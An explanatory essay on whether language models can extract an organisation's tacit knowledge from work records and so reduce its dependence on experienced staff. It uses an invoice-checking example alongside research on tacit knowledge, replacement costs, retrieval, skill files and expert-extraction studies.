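# Can language models capture an organisation's tacit knowledge and replace the workers who hold it?

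## What is tacit organisational knowledge, and why might language models change its value?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by experience and have not put into words, or cannot fully put into words. Codified knowledge is already written down, in textbooks, manuals or formulas. Organisations need both. A new employee can read the codified knowledge in a week or so, but takes months or years to learn the tacit knowledge from colleagues and mistakes. Until then, the firm depends on the people who already have it.

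Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, may reduce that dependence. They learn from very large amounts of text, and office work now constantly produces text, code and recordings. If these records contain enough traces of what an experienced employee knows, a model might learn to do what she does, and her employer would then need her less. How plausible this is depends a lot on the kind of knowledge, and the kinds are easiest to tell apart in a single job.

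### What an accounts specialist knows

Imagine a firm that makes packaging machinery and buys from about three hundred suppliers. Software matches each invoice against a purchase order and a delivery note and queues it for payment. An accounts specialist who has worked at the firm for eleven years decides which invoices to hold. She rarely lets through a bill the firm does not owe or holds up one it does.

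Some of the knowledge she uses is written in the payments manual. An invoice above €10,000 needs a second signature, and one without an order number goes back to the supplier. A new employee can learn these rules on their first morning by reading the manual.

The specialist could explain other things in a sentence, but nobody ever wrote them down. One haulier tends to bill twice in any month when its fuel surcharge changes. A small foundry gets its money in ten days instead of thirty because the managing director promised this by telephone six years ago. She never mentioned any of this because nobody asked, and it didn't occur to her that a colleague might not know it.

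Some invoices also look wrong to her before she knows why. Last spring she put an invoice from a long-standing supplier on hold, and the bank details turned out to belong to a fraudster. When her manager asked what had tipped her off, she mentioned the layout, then the date, then said it just didn't look like them. Her answer was honest but probably incomplete.

Other people hold some of the knowledge too. Whether to hold the steel supplier's invoice depends on whether the warehouse foreman thinks the last delivery was short, how badly production needs the next one, and whether the buyer is renegotiating the contract. It also depends on how late a payment can be before an old business partner takes it as an insult. Everyone who has been there a while has a feeling for that limit, though nobody ever decided it.

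### Knowing more than one can tell

The classic account of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. The economist David Autor later named this observation Polanyi's paradox. If people know more than they can tell, even a complete transcript of their instructions will leave out part of the skill.

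*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) offers an explanation for why people struggle to describe some of what they know. At any moment, a person attends to one thing while relying on many others. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small sensations and corrections to stay upright. People can describe what they attend to, but they know the things they rely on only through what those things contribute to the whole. About these things, Polanyi wrote, "we are uncertain, or entirely ignorant". Switching attention to the details does little to help, because a detail examined on its own loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. When the specialist focuses on the date on the invoice, she stops seeing the invoice as a whole, which is what looked wrong to her.

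Polanyi accepted that motion studies, in which an analyst records a worker's movements and breaks them down, can identify parts of a skill that the worker could not have named. So even when an expert cannot explain her method, someone else may be able to discover it. But a person who has the list of parts may not be able to put them back together.

Polanyi's phrase also covers cases that have rather little in common. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying how scientists pass on the ability to make an experiment work, divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

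Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls the second situation "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Such knowledge comes out bit by bit once people ask the right questions. The haulier's double billing and the foundry's ten days are examples. Collins later interpreted much of what he found in his first case as relational too. That case was a group of scientists in the early 1970s who were learning to build a new kind of laser and had to spend time with people who had already built one.

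Somatic tacit knowledge is a physical ability that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle explain it. The specialist's ability to spot a forged invoice is closer to this than to any other category in his scheme, because she has learned to recognise forgeries without being able to explain fully how she does it. The fit is imperfect because her skill doesn't involve physical movement.

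Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group or society, and individuals acquire it by living within it. The rules of a language are an example. Balancing on the bicycle is somatic, while knowing how to ride it through traffic is largely collective, because it depends on what other road users take for granted. The firm's sense of when lateness becomes an insult is a small, local example. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", which he presents as a statement about present science, not a prediction. In his book's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but people who share the standard still have to judge how far a loaf can fall short and be acceptable.

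The foreman's count and the buyer's negotiation, by contrast, are ordinary facts known to different people, the kind of dispersed knowledge that Friedrich Hayek made famous. The firm could collect them by asking everyone at the right moment, but they change, so it would have to ask again the next week.

In real jobs, relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge mostly occur together, and Collins adds that they feel alike to the person trying to learn them. A newcomer in the accounts department notices only that the specialist knows things he doesn't. If most of her advantage consists of answers to questions that nobody has asked, a patient interviewer or a model with access to her email could collect most of it. If it consists mainly of a shared sense of what the firm and its partners will tolerate, neither may be able to collect much. The proportions presumably differ a lot from job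 to job.

### What it costs to lose her

The specialist's know-how took years to develop partly because the relevant cases are rare. The haulier, for example, changes its surcharge perhaps three times a year. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, take the defining feature of knowledge work to be that people develop know-how by watching what succeeds and what fails, so it resides in individuals with limited time. Firms adapt by giving routine cases to less knowledgeable staff and passing the exceptions to those who know most. The specialist handles these exceptions. She cannot give her juniors a plan in advance because she doesn't know what she will think of an invoice until she sees it, so the difficult ones have to wait for her.

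Some of her know-how is also firm-specific knowledge, which is valuable in this firm but worth little elsewhere. A competitor that uses another haulier has no use for what she knows about this one, whereas her ability to spot forgeries would be much more useful to other employers. Firm-specific knowledge gives both her and the firm a reason to continue her employment, because if she leaves, it loses most of its value to her and the firm no longer has it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses an established term for the firm's loss, "corporate amnesia".

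That loss is hard to measure because people tend to quit or lose their jobs when something else is happening in the firm. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. They searched German social security records for full-time workers who died before the age of 65, between 1980 and 2007, with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the preceding five years. This excluded deaths after a long illness but kept those from accidents and strokes. They limited the search to firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff, where one person's absence is noticeable, and found 33,983 deaths. They matched each worker who died with one who had not, of the same age, sex and level of education and with similar earnings, in a firm of the same size with similar average pay. Then they compared how the two sets of firms changed.

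When a worker dies, colleagues' pay should rise only if the firm can't hire an equally good replacement at no cost, because the remaining staff then become more valuable and the firm will pay to keep them. Pay did rise. In the first year after a death, coworkers earned on average €187 (about 0.66%) more than they otherwise would have, and they were 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all coworkers together came to €4,241, about 13% of what the person who died had earned in a year. Colleagues in the same broad occupation gained most. The firms also recruited, but only 0.40 additional people on average in the first year, and these recruits were older and more experienced than their usual hires.

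These raises are small, but they imply larger replacement costs. Jäger and colleagues fitted a model in which a firm can fill a gap either by hiring or by paying its existing staff enough to stay, and does both until one more worker costs the same either way. The raises can therefore be used to estimate the cost of hiring, which they put at 65% to 278% of an annual salary. The low figure assumes that part of the extra pay was for longer hours; without that assumption, the range starts at about one and a half salaries. A rougher calculation without the model gives a figure within the full range. Each coworker received €534 more over five years and stayed 0.022 years longer, so the firms paid about €24,300 for each additional year of work they kept, close to one annual salary. Surveys of employers' hiring and training expenses typically give estimates of about one month's pay.

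The model also gives a rule for how much of this cost reaches the worker:

premium over the market wage = η / (1 + η) × cost of replacing one more worker

Here η measures how strongly the staff's willingness to stay responds to that premium. Jäger and colleagues estimate it at between 0.3 and 0.4, which makes the fraction roughly a quarter. At that fraction, an employee who would cost €40,000 to replace earns about €10,000 a year above the market wage because of the replacement cost, and anything that lowered that cost would reduce the premium. The exact figures are uncertain because the market wage is hard to estimate with this model.

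The study does not show exactly how much of the cost of replacing a worker comes from lost tacit knowledge, because replacement also involves advertising, waiting, training, and sometimes hiring the wrong person. Some results suggest that know-how matters. Only the deaths of people with more than ten years in the firm had a lasting, statistically clear effect on colleagues' pay, and deaths in occupations where pay rises little with experience had no clear effect. But the comparisons by education and managerial rank are too imprecise to be strong evidence. In the 2022 version of the paper, Jäger and Heining stressed that pay falls for coworkers in other occupations when a highly skilled or specialised worker dies, as one would expect if their work had depended on that worker's. The 2024 estimates still point in that direction, but with wide margins of error. The study is best read as an upper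 bound on what a small German firm, before language models existed, would have saved if it could have kept a leaver's know-how.

### From stated rules to examples

Employers and programmers tried to get know-how out of people's heads long before language models. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that applied rules obtained from specialists. Cho and colleagues describe two stages for this family of methods. An interviewer first drew the knowledge out of the expert, by asking questions or having her think aloud, and then turned it into a decision tree or if-then rules. This works well for the haulier, where the rule is to check for a duplicate if the fuel surcharge changed this month. For the forged invoice, the interviewer would have come away with the layout and the date, and the program would then have put every invoice from a supplier with a new letterhead on hold.

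This was typical of the method. It relied on experts to state their own reasoning, much of which they could not put into words. It also took so much labour that a firm could cover only a small part of its expertise, and the rules might be out of date by the time anyone used them.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, based an argument about the labour market on this experience. A programmer can automate a task only when somebody understands it well enough to write out the steps. Computers had therefore taken over a lot of clerical and repetitive production work, but much less of the work that called for judgement, flexibility or common sense. On this view, tacit knowledge protected certain jobs from automation. Autor thought machine learning might overcome this limit, though he doubted at the time how far it would reach.

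Machine learning does not need anyone to state the specialist's rule, or even to know it. A programmer supplies fifty thousand past invoices, each with her decision to pay or hold, and the system adjusts itself until its output matches her decisions. By 2024 Autor had changed his emphasis considerably. In a passage that Ide and Talamàs quote, he describes the capabilities of AI as "precisely the inverse" of those of earlier computing, strong in tasks that need tacit knowledge and no longer dependent on hard-coded procedures.

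Unlike earlier systems, which usually needed tables of labelled cases, language models can work from untidy material such as emails and call transcripts, and they can express what they find in ordinary sentences. Cho and colleagues build on both abilities, arguing that an expert's tacit knowledge is embedded in her behaviour even when she can't articulate it, so a model that studies the behaviour may be able to write out the steps for a novice.

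Ide and Talamàs stress instead that a model may absorb the pattern without anyone ever being able to read it. The knowledge is then codified for machines but still tacit for people. Whether or not people can read it, the knowledge becomes easy to copy. The specialist can look at one invoice at a time, whereas a firm can run as many copies of a model as it has computing power for. If her know-how can be copied, it is no longer scarce, and its scarcity was what made her expensive to lose. Ide and Talamàs assume in their economic model that AI can acquire tacit knowledge, citing among other work Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support agents, but they do not test this assumption on a job like hers.

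### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the case for thinking that language models threaten the specialist's position has six premises.

1. Her work leaves records: the invoices, her decisions, her emails to suppliers, her messages to the foreman.
2. Those records contain her know-how, or enough traces of it.
3. A model can extract it.
4. The model can act on it when new invoices arrive.
5. Her employer may use the model this way, as far as the law, her contract and her colleagues allow.
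6. The firm can then manage without her at little cost.

Collins would now object to the premise that records contain the know-how. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) grants that the new AI systems could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. But *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that experts settle a good deal in talk among themselves that never gets into the literature. Its example is a paper from the fringe of gravitational-wave physics that Collins had sent to several specialists. They all declined to follow it up, although one praised the text, equations and figures. They had never heard of the author or the journal, something about the style seemed off, and it was another attack on relativity, long after physicists had lost interest in those. Noticing that an invoice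 looks wrong for its supposed sender takes quite similar judgement.

The objection is weaker for a firm, though, because an employer's servers are full of emails and text messages between people who already know each other, which are rare on the public internet. Collins and Thorne themselves treat such messages as a continuation of conversation. But neither the servers nor the internet captures what the specialist and the foreman say to each other in the corridor.

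The six premises combine three claims that people often treat as one. Know-how is *discoverable* if someone can find and state it using the records and people available to the firm. It is *reproducible* if a model can apply it to new cases about as well as its original holder. A worker is *substitutable* if the firm would lose little if she left, because a model, or a cheaper worker with a model, can do the job. None of these guarantees the next, and they need not occur in that order.

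Suppose the firm reviews ten years of held invoices and correctly concludes that the specialist holds steel invoices when she suspects a short delivery. Anyone can now read that rule, but a model that has it still can't apply it, because her suspicion comes from the foreman, who never types anything. In this case the firm can discover her know-how but can't reproduce it. The reverse can happen with the forgeries. A model trained on her past decisions might catch as many as she does, even though neither she nor the firm's programmers can say what it responds to.

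The firm may still need her even if a model matches her on every type of invoice. Someone has to ring the foundry and apologise, and the auditors want a named person who answers for the payments. Suppliers also change, so the model's knowledge becomes outdated unless somebody keeps making new decisions for it to learn from. But the firm might let her go even when the model is clearly worse than she is. If a junior clerk with the model lets through an extra €15,000 of bad invoices a year and costs €30,000 less to employ, the firm saves €15,000 a year but loses a good part of what she knew.

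## How are work records turned into something a model can use?

Suppose the steel supplier emailed the firm two years ago to say that it had changed banks. If a clerk asks today where to send the supplier's money, a model only has to find that email. No message mentions the haulier's double billing. The records do contain the haulier's invoices, the dates of its surcharge changes and the specialist's decisions, but the pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them. Searching the records for stated facts can recover only what someone has already put into words, so to recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, a model has to infer an unstated rule from many decisions.

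Inferring rules is harder. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models of the time long documents containing knowledge they could not have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country, and tasks that depended on that knowledge. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks overall, but only 11.8% of those that required them to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 31.1% with experimental data but only 16.8% with observational data. Invoices are observational data, because nobody changed the surcharge while keeping everything else the same to see what the specialist would do. Newer models presumably score higher, but this difficulty comes partly from the data.

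### Searching the records when a question comes up

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and searches the records when someone asks a question. The firm first splits its emails, invoices and chat logs into short pieces and indexes them. A search program then ranks the pieces by shared words or similar meaning and copies the best ten or fifty into the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. Retrieval requires searchable records but no examples of past decisions, and new emails are available immediately.

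Searches of work records often miss relevant evidence. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, tested retrieval on 39,190 simulated workplace items, including chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best system scored only about 33 on average, mainly because it answered from incomplete evidence. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) also identifies retrieval as the problem, since its system answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly when given the right evidence directly.

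Contradictory records are another problem. The accounts department could easily have three emails about the steel supplier's bank: one with the old account, one with the new account and one from a fraudster. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 office projects in which people corrected figures and revised reports while the old versions stayed on file. With fifty retrieved records per question, the strongest of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 68.0% of all questions but only 55.2% of those on which sources disagreed.

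Retrieval fails in a more basic way for the haulier. A search for the haulier's name returns its invoices, but no single invoice contains the rule.

### Showing the model past cases

The firm can instead put past invoices and the specialist's decision on each into the context, and ask the model to decide a new one the same way. This requires consistently recorded decisions and a long context. At 500 tokens (word fragments) per invoice, 2,000 invoices come to a million tokens, and models tend to use a context less well as it grows. Dou and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fall by more than 20% between their shortest and longest inputs. Adding examples may also stop helping. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-5 had to work out altered rules of arithmetic from up to 512 examples, but it stopped improving after about 32.

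Many systems therefore show the model only the few past cases most similar to the new one, so those cases can strongly influence its decision. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests that a written policy left open. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a holiday rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund six times out of six when it saw three near-copies of the request marked "deny", and granted it six times out of six when only the marks were changed to "approve". Over 65 requests, changing the marks from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong roughly halved the effect.

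The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the marks in this way, but past cases still influenced them. When the cases had no marks, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison. Even correctly marked cases lowered Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with human judges by 19.7 points. Yao and colleagues deliberately wrote cases that were close calls, so the effect should be smaller for routine invoices, but the specialist's invoices are mostly close calls.

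### Training on past cases

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model tends to make the same decisions on past invoices as the specialist did. The model then needs no examples in its context. The firm needs a model it can train and usually hundreds or thousands of consistent examples, and it has to repeat the training when suppliers change.

The main question is how far such training carries over to new situations. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on one model, a system for Korean companies that chooses among seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact or passing the request to a human. On the kinds of policy it had trained on, it chose correctly about 94% of the time in under a tenth of a second. Letting it reason first took about nine seconds and did not detectably improve its accuracy.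 But on 300 cases under unfamiliar policies, reasoning first raised accuracy by 17.3 points.

Han and colleagues also trained the model on examples chosen to teach two distinctions between actions. Its accuracy on these was 17.5 and 20.0 points higher than that of a model trained on the same amount of random data. They detected no improvement on a distinction that the examples left out. Training a model on the haulier's invoices would therefore probably teach it about the haulier, but not much about the next supplier that bills twice for some other reason. The accounts department would also have nothing to read or correct.

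### Writing the rules down

A skill file contains the rules in plain text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced its Agent Skills format in late 2025 and made it an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a skill seems relevant, the agent loads the rest of its SKILL.md and opens other files in the folder only as needed. The folder can also contain small programs, such as one that checks for duplicate invoices.

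Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* estimates that a person can write a first working skill file in 15 to 30 minutes. But the file will contain only the rules that person can state. To find other rules, the firm gives a model batches of past cases with the decisions and asks which rules would separate the held invoices from the paid ones. Cho and colleagues found that what models inferred from experts' behaviour in this general way helped more than what the experts wrote.

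The model has to find the right level of generality. *MIND-Skill* (2026) warns that a skill can be so tied to the original case that it fits no other, or so abstract that it adds nothing to the task description. For example, a rule for handling invoices would be too specific if it said "hold invoice 48213" and too abstract if it said "be careful with unusual invoices". A reasonable rule can also do damage, since a skill may mislead an agent when its assumptions don't match the task (*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026).

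Testing greatly improves the skills that agents write. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that human-curated skills raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with none. Some of these skills were wrong but written with confidence, and the agents never opened others. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise its skills after seeing how they performed in scored trial runs. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, the revised skills reached 60.7%, against 56.4% for the human-curated ones. Every SkillsBench task comes with a program that checks the result, but an ordinary work record such as an invoice does not.

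### Interviewing the staff

An agent can also question employees. It asks one of them about something it doesn't know, adds the answer to its notes, checks for remaining gaps, and then asks again or moves on to a colleague that person mentioned. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure 864 times in simulated companies of 20 to 200 people. The agent had to reconstruct the description of a data table from facts scattered among the staff. In 94.9% of the runs, its final version mentioned every column. In the largest companies, it usually did this without reaching the one employee who knew everything.

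However, the staff in these simulations were also language models. Each had its facts written out in its instructions, so the knowledge was tacit only in the sense that nobody had asked for it yet. Mentioning a column is also much easier than explaining it well. An interviewing agent could probably get the foundry's ten days out of the specialist, but it would probably get no further than her manager did on the forged invoice. Real employees also forget things, and some would rather not share what they know.

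### Recording the screen

Ordinary records show what the specialist decided but rarely what she looked at first. Screen recording captures some of this missing information. A program logs the open window, every keystroke and every click, with an image of the screen around each click. Software then splits the log into cases, for example by starting a new case when a new invoice number appears. Employers such as Meta have begun to collect such recordings.

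A model can be trained on work records to choose the next action from what is on the screen. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in training data towards sequences of states, actions and observations. A model can learn from these sequences which buttons to press without learning why.

In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the reasons as well. They recorded two auditors at a large Chinese logistics carrier ruling on appeals about liability for damaged parcels. A model that can interpret images turned 476 of the 555 recorded cases into usable notes on what the auditors had consulted and noticed, and a language model condensed the notes into 62 rules. The rules did not help at first, when five models averaged 69.2% correct decisions with them and 70.3% without. The researchers then went through eight rounds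 of grouping the errors by cause, correcting the rules and testing again. In the process they found conventions that no manual mentioned. For example, a reviewer's comment that began with "C:" meant the reviewer was reassigning liability and had in effect approved the appeal.

The average rose to 78.9%, but this was measured on the same cases the researchers had used to correct the rules. On 139 other cases, Claude Opus 4.6 made the right decision 77.2% of the time with the corrected rules and 82.7% with no rules, although the rules did help it name the right category. For 22 days, the carrier also used a version of the rules written as an ordinary program. On a separate set of 1,462 cases, the program was right 77.3% of the time, while approving every appeal would have been right 76.6% of the time. The program did catch some of the appeals that deserved rejection. The method clearly uncovered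 undocumented knowledge, but the decisions improved much less than that might suggest.

### Two thousand invoices

For the accounts specialist, a firm would probably combine several of these routes. Suppose it receives about 1,000 invoices a month and she holds about 20. An analyst collects all 400 that she held in the past twenty months, plus a random sample of 1,600 that she paid. The analyst attaches each invoice's order, delivery note and related messages, but only those that existed when the specialist decided whether to pay, because a later email about a forgery would reveal the answer. The analyst records later outcomes, such as a credit note or a confirmed fraud, in a separate column.

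The analyst sets aside the invoices from the last five months (100 held and 400 paid) for testing and gives a model the other 1,500. The analyst splits them by date because invoices from the same month resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the test invoices into the training data.

The model compares each held invoice with ones from the same supplier that the specialist paid, and proposes rules along with the invoices that support them. One rule is to hold a second bill from the haulier in any month when its surcharge changed. This rule rests on only four surcharge changes, so it is little more than a good guess. The model also proposes holding steel invoices above €20,000, any invoice with an unfamiliar layout, and every invoice from one courier firm.

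Of the 500 invoices set aside, the rules hold 80 of the 100 that she held and 30 of the 400 that she paid. They match her decisions in 90% of cases, but paying every invoice would match them in 80%. The sample also contains a far larger share of held invoices than normal work does. In an ordinary month, the same rules would hold about 16 of the 20 invoices that she holds, and about 74 that she would have paid.

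The analyst now asks the specialist about the 50 disagreements, which is easier for her than explaining her whole job. Of the 20 invoices that only she held, 12 were smaller steel invoices for deliveries that the foreman had told her were short. Five were requests for advance payment from a supplier that, according to the local paper, was nearly bankrupt. She can't explain the other three. Of the 30 that only the rules held, 18 were large steel invoices for complete deliveries, 11 came from suppliers with a new letterhead, and one was a duplicate that she had missed.

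The model had used the size of a steel invoice as a poor substitute for the foreman's opinion, so the analyst replaces that rule with an instruction to ask him. The analyst also adds an exception to the layout rule for redesigns that the supplier has confirmed by telephone. These 500 invoices are no longer a fair test of the rules because the analyst has used them to revise the rules, so the analyst has to test the new version on next month's invoices.

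Finally, the analyst stores the result as a skill. Its description specifies that the agent should use it before paying any supplier, and SKILL.md contains the general rules. A second file has notes on individual suppliers, and a small program checks for duplicates. Each rule comes with a date, the supporting invoices and the name of whoever confirmed it, so that a colleague can remove it when it no longer applies, for example when the haulier gets a new billing system. The three unexplained invoices stay in the folder as examples, and with enough examples the firm could try fine-tuning.

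### Was she right?

The specialist holds every invoice from the courier firm because it overcharged badly eight years ago. Ten of the 80 holds on which she and the rules agreed were courier invoices, and all ten invoices were correct. The analyst asked her only about disagreements, so never asked about these ten. A model trained only on her decisions will reproduce this old grudge along with her skill.

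The firm needs outcome labels to tell the two apart. These record how a decision turned out, which here means whether the firm owed the money and not just whether the specialist paid it. The analyst put these labels in the separate column, and can use them to drop the courier rule and count the missed duplicate in the rules' favour. Without outcome labels, a perfect score would show only that the rules match the specialist's decisions, including her mistakes.

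*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes several systems that learn skills from experience and begin by selecting past attempts, often keeping only the successful ones. *SkillForge* (2026) also learns from failures. It tells a model whether each attempt succeeded and has it judge whether the skill caused the result, had no effect on it or made it worse. This judgement is needed because an invoice, for example, can be processed correctly despite a bad rule.

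Good outcome labels are hard to get in an accounts department. When a clerk holds an invoice, the supplier will soon object, but hardly anyone re-examines the invoices she paid, so an unnoticed overpayment counts as a correct decision. The firm could use other models to fill in the missing labels, but Han and colleagues had little success with a similar approach. They had two commercial models independently judge which action a written policy called for. Agreement was only 0.47 on one set of cases and 0.40 on another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They ended up constructing artificial cases for which a program could compute the answer.

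Labels can also become less reliable once the model is in use. The auditors at the logistics carrier saw the program's recommendation before they ruled, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may have biased their decisions towards it and inflated the measured accuracy. The same could happen to the specialist as soon as she starts to trust the rules. To avoid this, she would have to decide on at least some invoices before seeing the model's suggestion.

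## Can a model state what the expert cannot?

The accounts specialist could not tell her manager what was wrong with the forged invoice. If her past decisions contain the answer, a model that reads them might write down a rule that she could not. To test this, researchers need two descriptions of the same skill, one from interviews with experts and one that a model inferred from the experts' work. They then need to test which better helps someone who lacks the skill. Cho and colleagues did this for mathematics tutoring.

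### Two accounts of good tutoring

The researchers reused 700 excerpts from real tutoring sessions with children in their first five years of school, which Wang and colleagues had assembled for an earlier study. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and an expert teacher later wrote an alternative reply. In one excerpt, a child is asked how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answers ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

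Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply and condensed the answers into three steps. The tutor infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip, then picks a strategy from a list of ten, and finally identifies the intention behind it from another list of ten.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, as many as fitted into its context. They asked it to compare the novices' replies with the experts' and list the decisions that experts make before they reply. They repeated this ten times and got similar lists. A typical one has eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check that the child has understood, and end with praise.

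For comparison, they also asked GPT-4o for the experts' steps without showing it any excerpts, and again with the excerpts but requiring exactly three steps. GPT-4o could not have copied the interview steps, because its training data ended about two weeks before they appeared online.

### Replies from the model and from novices

GPT-4o then wrote replies to 122 new mistakes, with each set of steps and without any. It also scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human it sounded, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. Replies that used the extracted steps scored 0.246 points higher than replies that used the experts' own account.

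In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues had people write the replies. They used Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to recruit 500 Americans with no experience of tutoring mathematics, and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each participant saw three worked examples, received one set of steps or none, and replied to five mistakes. The researchers then measured how far each reply scored below an expert's reply to the same mistake, this time averaging only the scores for usefulness and caring.

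| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' three steps, from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, without excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's three steps, from excerpts | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from excerpts, any number | 0.72 | –0.09 |

The experts' account roughly halved the gap between novices and experts, and the extracted steps narrowed it by a further 0.517 points, to about zero. The novices may still have been worse than the experts, because the margin of error runs from 0.78 points better to 0.61 points worse. Individual replies also varied widely. In a simple regression, the kind of guidance a novice received explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

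### Mostly a kinder tone

The improvement was mainly in caring. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on the extracted steps scored 0.448 points higher for caring than those based on the experts' account, and 0.119 points higher for sounding human. They also scored 0.170 points higher for usefulness, but that difference could be chance. Among the novices, the extracted steps narrowed the gap in caring by 0.818 points more than the experts' account did, but made no clear difference to usefulness. About 60% of the replies from novices with the extracted steps began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of the replies from novices with the steps GPT-4o wrote without excerpts.

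Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o put into words what experts struggle to articulate, as Polanyi's paradox would suggest. But the experts had mentioned encouragement. Their account includes "Encourage the student" among its ten strategies and "Motivate the student" among its ten intentions. GPT-4o moved encouragement to the second of eight steps and made it something a novice can do straight away. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge. The result is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can recover knowledge that experts cannot express.

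Format may also explain part of the gain. The experts' account is a set of categories, useful for classifying replies, while the extracted steps are instructions. When GPT-4o had to fit its own account into three steps, the replies no longer scored clearly higher than those based on the experts' three steps. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that a fixed structure loses the nuances of expert behaviour. The result could also mean that eight concrete instructions work better than three abstract ones, whoever writes them. Researchers could check this by rewriting the experts' interviews as eight instructions and repeating the test.

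### How much came from the experts' work?

Before it read any excerpts, GPT-4o wrote tutoring steps from general knowledge, and these did about as well as the experts' account in both experiments. Adding the excerpts raised the scores of the model's replies by 0.284 points. With only one to three excerpts, the scores were unstable and no higher than those of the experts' own replies. With more excerpts, they rose and then levelled off, which suggests that GPT-4o was finding a pattern and not just copying the style of a few examples.

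Cho and colleagues also tried ordinary teaching tips from two university websites, which did about as well overall as the extracted steps. The extracted steps made the replies more useful than the tips did, by 0.404 points for one set and 0.603 for the other, but not more caring. So the model probably learned something specific about mathematics tutoring from the experts' work, though the experts had also conveyed most of it in their interviews.

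GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. When the researchers repeated the model's half of the study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025, the extracted steps again beat the experts' account. But they no longer clearly beat the steps that the same models wrote without excerpts. The older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from extracted steps. A better model may extract more but also need the excerpts less, because its training data contains so much about teaching arithmetic.

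This makes it hard to generalise from tutoring to an accounts department. A model cannot work out from general knowledge that a particular haulier bills twice when its fuel surcharge changes. It would have to get nearly all such firm-specific knowledge from the firm's records, and the study does not test that case.

### A model as the judge

GPT-4o scored the replies in the main study, including those it had written itself. Cho and colleagues repeated the scoring with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, and got similar results. They also asked four undergraduates and four doctoral students, who averaged nearly three years' experience of tutoring mathematics, to rate 40 of the replies without knowing which guidance each was based on. GPT-4o's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs, with a correlation of 0.71 overall (1 would mean an identical order), 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness.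 Its scores were therefore less reliable for usefulness, which matters more to a child's learning, and may have missed real differences in it. No child saw any of the replies, so nobody knows whether the extracted steps lead to better arithmetic.

Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, gives a further reason for caution about such scores. Four models judged which answer in each of 112 pairs sounded more like a given public figure. Two significantly preferred answers based on a stereotype of the person, and the other two had no clear preference. The models agreed much better when there was an answer key. Caring has no answer key, although the human tutors' ratings provide some reassurance here.

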